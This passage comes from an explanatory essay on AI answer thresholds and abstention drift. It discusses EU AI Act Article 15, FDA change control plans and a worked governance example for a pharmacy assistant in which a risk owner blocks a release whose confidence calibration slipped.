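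Anthropic also leaves the threshold open. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Anthropic's model Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest. It also asks Claude to be calibrated, according to thezvi's summary in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Calibration makes a threshold meaningful but doesn't determine where it should be, since a perfectly calibrated model could answer at 30% confidence or wait for 95%. Anthropic could set a threshold for medical questions in the more specific guidelines it writes for Claude.

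### Legal rules for systems that keep changing

The European Commission's *Article 15* page includes the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rule will start to apply on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Annex III date was originally August 2, 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. The pharmacy assistant would probably fall under the 2028 date if it counted as a medical device.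 A general chatbot would usually not be high-risk just because a patient asked it about an antibiotic.

Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be subject to the obligations only after "significant changes in their designs". A developer could retrain such a system every week without any one update being significant, even if the updates together halved its abstention rate. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

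It's also unclear whether Article 15(4) covers this kind of drift. If an assistant abstains so rarely that its training data contain few ratings of abstentions, its outputs are influencing its inputs, which fits the article's wording fairly well. But if users dislike "I don't know", the pressure comes from them and not from earlier outputs. A developer might also argue that a system it retrains and tests before each release does not "continue to learn". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets Article 15's robustness requirement as resilience against performance disruptions. A slow change that users welcome might not count as a disruption.

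Two other parts of Article 15 may be more useful. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. The effect of these requirements depends on which measure of accuracy the developer declares. In the ten-question example, lowering the threshold from 75% to 50% raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 40% to 60%, so a developer who had declared that share could report an improvement. But selective risk also rose, and a developer who had declared it along with coverage would have to explain the change.

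The EU's AI Office can also obtain internal records in some cases. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Office supervises that system and can order the company to provide access to it and keep relevant documents. Outside researchers have much less access. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, which tracks how often models refuse to write about more than 400 social issues. A standards body could use factual questions to monitor abstention in the same way, and might catch a fall in abstention that a company had missed or kept quiet about.

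The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical tool for medical AI, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance how it intends to modify a device, and once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application each time. The agency's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should cover the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their effects. Some modifications still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

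Such a plan could catch threshold drift if it included a limit on abstention. For example, it could allow monthly retraining as long as the measured threshold stayed within four percentage points of the FDA-authorized version's threshold. A plan that covered only overall accuracy could miss the drift. The law firm Knobbe points out that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, and it covers only medical devices. But any developer could write a similar plan voluntarily.

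### One way to divide control

The pharmacy chain and the developer could divide control so that whoever knows most about each decision makes it. The figures in this example are invented.

The chain's pharmacists begin by writing down the penalty for a wrong answer. For questions about drug interactions, they settle on the earlier value of −9, so the default threshold is 90%. They record their reasons and the date so that a later reviewer can challenge the penalty as well as the threshold.

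The risk owner then sets a floor of 70%, the threshold from the earlier example of a patient who can't reach a pharmacist. Nobody, including the product team and the chain, can lower the threshold below this floor to improve ratings, and no automatic training process can either.

Users can choose a threshold between 70% and 95%. Most people find such percentages hard to interpret, so the app asks whether the patient can reach a pharmacist today. If she can't, it offers to lower the threshold to 70% for that question and warns her that up to three in ten such answers may be wrong. Her original answer, with a 60% chance of being right, stays hidden at every setting. If the chain finds that many patients can't reach anyone, it should pay for an evening phone line, which would make abstention more useful.

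The default threshold changes only when the risk owner signs a change record, because with a floor alone it could still slide from 90% to 70%. The product team owns the reward and can train on user ratings, while the risk owner controls the threshold, the graded questions and the conversion of scores into probabilities. A rule outside the model applies the threshold. The risk owner blocks any release whose measured threshold is more than four percentage points below that of the reference release.

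The following record shows how this might work for the fourteenth release.

| Entry | Release 14, drug interactions |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Double the weight of thumbs-up ratings in the reward |
| Proposed by | Product team |
| Expected benefit | Clearer replies; 4% more thumbs-up in the A/B test |
| Expected effect on abstention | A fall, because patients notice only about 30% of errors |
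| Threshold written in the rule | 90% in every release |
| Measured threshold | Release 1 (reference): 90%; release 13: 87%; release 14: 84% |
| Answers that release 1 would have withheld | 200 graded: 172 right, 28 wrong |
| Value of those answers | 172 − 28 × 9 = −80 points |
| Cause | Training inflated the confidence scores |
| Decision | Blocked until the team recalibrates the scores |
| Test after recalibration | Measured threshold 89%; released |
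| Decided by | Risk owner |
| Objection | Product team expects more complaints about abstentions |
| Next review | In eight weeks, with 200 withheld answers graded |
| Reason to reverse the release | Measured threshold below 86% |

The threshold fell by only three percentage points from release 13 to release 14, so release 14 would have passed if it had been compared only with the previous version. But the threshold had fallen six points since the reference release. Of the 200 additional answers, 86% were right, but under the agreed penalty for errors, patients would have been better off without them. Recalibration was enough to restore the threshold, so the product team kept its new reward and its clearer replies.

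Recording even the settings that nobody means to change can help catch accidental changes. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings because users preferred faster responses. The same update unintentionally reduced it at the Extended setting, which people choose for more thorough reasoning. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4. An automatic comparison with recorded values could have caught the mistake before release.

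### Cost, delay and false precision

Grading takes the most time. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 200 answers take about 17 hours for one topic. That's reasonable for drug interactions but excessive for a trivia game, where a developer could write down the threshold and check it occasionally instead. The developer can also share much of the testing work across topics by running each release on the same fixed questions, whose correct answers are already known.

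Delay is a bigger problem for a company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does. Grading 200 new answers for each version would take about 80 hours of expert time a day. Such a company could agree on limits in advance, as in a change control plan, and let software approve any version that stays within those limits on the fixed questions. Experts would grade a weekly sample and investigate versions that fail. The company would release fewer versions on days when one fails, which seems acceptable if an error can injure someone.

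The objection about false precision is harder to answer, because nobody can show that a wrong answer about blood thinners is exactly nine times as bad as a right answer is good. A ratio of five would put the threshold at 83%, and a ratio of twenty would put it at 95%. But any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down. The people involved can record a range of ratios and check whether the decision changes within it. In the example, the 200 additional answers do more harm than good if an error is more than about six times as bad as a right answer is good (172/28), so the pharmacists only need to agree on whether the ratio is above or below that figure.

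The measured threshold is also uncertain, by about two percentage points in the earlier audit example, so a limit of one point would block many releases because of measurement error alone. In long replies with many claims, the developer could apply the threshold only to claims that could lead to injury if wrong, such as a dose or a statement that two drugs are safe together, and leave the rest to the model's ordinary judgment.
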